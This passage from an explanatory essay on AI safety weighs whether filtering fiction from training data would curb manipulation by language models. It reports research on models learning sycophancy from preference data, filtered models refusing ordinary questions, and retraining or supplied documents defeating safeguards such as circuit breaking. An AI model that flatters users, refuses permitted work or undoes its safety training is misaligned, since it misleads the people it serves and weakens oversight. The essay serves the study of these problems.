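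Most of the increase came from about half of the pairs, in which one model had written all the better responses and another all the worse ones. The first model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the second. When the researchers swapped the labels in those pairs, so that the student learned to prefer the second model's responses, its rate of giving way fell to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs barely helped. This mechanism depends on comparing responses. Ordinary training on the better responses alone had less than half the effect, so pretraining on novels may not work the same way. But the experiment shows that a developer can filter out every visible example of a social behaviour and still train a model that has it.

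Filtering also doesn't affect text that a user supplies later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper along with each biology question, the models could answer well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about models that can search the web. This matters for persuasion because models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were most persuasive with information prompts, which called for facts and evidence that a search engine can provide. Similarly, someone who wants a model to imitate a colleague's writing can put that colleague's emails in the prompt.

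Imitation of a famous novelist is the most likely exception, because the style comes mostly from one person's books and a filter can remove nearly all of them. But Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few books' worth of text produced convincing imitations, so the protection would not last if users could fine-tune the model.

### What a model would lose

Removing fiction from the training data would make models worse at writing it. The BERT model that Roland and So trained without novels was much worse at predicting words in unseen novels than the one trained partly on novels. Training on dialogue from books also improved role-play in the *CoSER* experiments. Novelists, game designers and teachers who use role-play would notice the difference. People who never ask for a story might notice it too, if fiction helps a model keep track of who knows what in an ordinary conversation.

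A filtered model might also be worse at recognising manipulation. People ask assistants whether a message is a scam or whether a partner's behaviour is controlling, and companies use models to screen messages for fraud. The closest evidence is about toxic language. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models became steadily better at detecting toxic text as they trained on more of it. It also cites a finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering out toxic text makes a model worse at identifying it.

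The effect of filtering fiction on safety depends on whether novels teach a model something about manipulation that no other text does. If they do, filtering would reduce the risk but also damage the model's ability to protect people from manipulation. If fraud warnings, court opinions and advice forums teach a model to manipulate people without novels, they probably also teach it to recognise manipulation, so filtering fiction would have little effect on either ability. In both cases, filtering would make the model worse at creative writing.

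Filtering fiction also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026), a critique of alignment techniques, points out that the tools developers use to remove harmful text can also suppress information that a government dislikes. If the filtered dataset is public, it can affect other developers' models without their knowledge. A classifier for manipulative novels would be more useful for censorship than a classifier for nerve agents, because building it would require the kind of judgements about literature that censors make.

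### Whether bad text makes correction easier

Filtering could even make a model harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. They then tried to make the models less toxic. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts, using a toxicity score from 0 to 100.

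| Correction | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example responses | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred responses | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model without any correction, but less toxic whichever correction was applied. Steering the model away from a direction associated with toxicity had by far the largest effect. Strong steering made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did not, and it still reduced toxicity by more than strong steering did in the clean model. The benefit of including 4chan shrank when it made up more than 10% of the training data.

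The proposed explanation is geometric. A network represents more concepts than it has room for, so some of their directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, its *entanglement* is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

In a toy network, a rare concept's entanglement, or how much its direction in the network's internal activity overlaps with those of other concepts, fell as the amount of training data about it increased. If a model has rarely encountered toxic language, its direction for toxicity may overlap with the direction for something harmless, such as informality, in which case suppressing one will damage the other. Li, Chen and colleagues did not measure entanglement directly in the larger models, but they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from a model's internal activity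 when the model had been trained on 4chan.

The same could be true of deception. A model trained on many stories about liars may represent lying clearly enough for post-training to suppress it. The closest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who found that a model trained throughout on examples of misbehaving AI behaved better after post-training than one trained on filtered data. Li, Chen and colleagues mention role-play as an area where excluding some data would seem natural but could have unintended consequences. However, a novel is a harder case than a forum full of slurs, because recognising a lie takes much more context than recognising a slur.

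Rathi and Radford found what seems to be the opposite with one kind of filtering but not with another. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained without medical tokens learned this better than an unfiltered one. It refused about twice as many medical questions and hardly any others. But the model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

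The researchers explain the two different results by what each task requires. A model can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words, but to identify toxic text it has to distinguish between different uses of familiar words. The filtered models also did worse than the unfiltered one at telling whether tokens came from papers on neurology or on infectious disease, which is a finer distinction. Manipulation, like toxicity, can use familiar words. "I'm only telling you this because I care about you," for example, can be sincere or controlling. So a model trained without stories of manipulation could well be harder to train against it.

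### Alternatives to removing fiction

Developers can leave fiction in the corpus and add examples of good behaviour. The examples affect what a model tends to do more than what it can do. Once Tice and colleagues had added good examples, filtering helped little further, and not at all when they added the examples after midtraining. *Safety Pretraining* describes a combined approach in which developers filter web text, rewrite some of the unsafe parts into safer narratives, and add examples of a model refusing harmful requests. For fiction, a developer could keep a novel about a con artist and add a commentary on how the deception works and whom it hurts. The model would learn to recognise the deception and learn reasons not to use it.

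Another option is to let a model learn a dangerous ability in a part that developers can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues did this by adding a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network. Training then followed three steps:

1. When the model trains on ordinary text, the core of the network learns, sometimes with one of the modules switched on so that the core can work with or without it.
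2. When it trains on text about a restricted subject, such as virology, that subject's module always learns, while the core learns only some of the time.
3. After training, the developer switches the module off for most users and leaves it on for those with a legitimate need.

In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, a model with the module off performed much like one trained on filtered data. One training run covered every combination of subjects, whereas filtering needs a separate model for each combination.

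This method is also less affected by missing labels, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls a critical challenge for filtering. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues labelled only half of the data, a filtered model predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model did after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for a model with modules. They suspect that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. This could be an advantage for fiction, which is hard to label. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that already consist of many specialised parts, called experts. It trains only the experts and the components that choose between them, so that hazardous knowledge moves into experts that a developer can delete.

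A fiction module would let a developer offer one version of a model to novelists and another to a bank, but it is less likely to keep the ability to manipulate people out of the model's core. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate an unwanted ability cleanly from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. An assistant has to understand people's feelings and beliefs to comfort or teach them, and manipulating them takes much the same understanding. The core would also still learn from forums and emails. The researchers do not know whether the separation would survive post-training.

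Post-training can target the behaviour itself, whatever text it came from. A developer can reward a model for accurate claims as well as for persuasive ones, or train it to refuse to impersonate a real person. But anyone with access to the weights can usually undo such training. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and post-training complement each other. They tested *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. It stopped models from using biology abstracts supplied with a question, but later training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid it. Filtering held up better against later training but did not stop models from using the supplied abstracts. No combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents.

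For models that stay on a company's servers, limits on use may be the most direct protection. The same persuasive skill does more harm when somebody uses it to message a million voters than when a student uses it to prepare for a debate. A company can watch for mass messaging, restrict how many accounts one customer can run, and check who wants to clone a voice. None of this works once people can download the model. Filtering therefore has the most to offer for open models, but those are also the models in which somebody can most easily restore a skill by training on free books and arguments.

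### Manipulation in the EU code and company policies

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers both manipulation and filtering. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that these developers must work out scenarios for how each risk could arise.

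If a risk is unacceptable, developers have to reduce it. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces a commitment that calls for "appropriate safety mitigations along the entire model lifecycle", which includes pretraining. The law firm BCLP lists filtering and cleaning training data among the code's examples of mitigations, along with changing a model's behaviour and staging access to it. A developer could therefore respond to manipulation by filtering training data, but could equally choose one of the other measures.

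The code's principles give some reason to prefer measures other than filtering fiction. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* encourages targeted methods that reduce a risk while preserving useful abilities, such as limiting biological threats without unduly weakening biomedical research. Removing all fiction to prevent manipulation would be hard to call targeted. The chapter also calls for measures proportionate to the risk and recognises alternatives that achieve equal safety more efficiently.

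Companies already filter training data for other reasons. A safety framework hosted by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists filtering as a safety measure, alongside staged access and making a model's reasoning visible. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is somewhat more specific, stating that Beam's developers removed personal data and sexual content from the pretraining corpus and plan to add detection of individual harms. A filter for sexual content may also remove a good deal of fiction, since romance was the largest genre in BookCorpus, even though the filter isn't aimed at manipulation.
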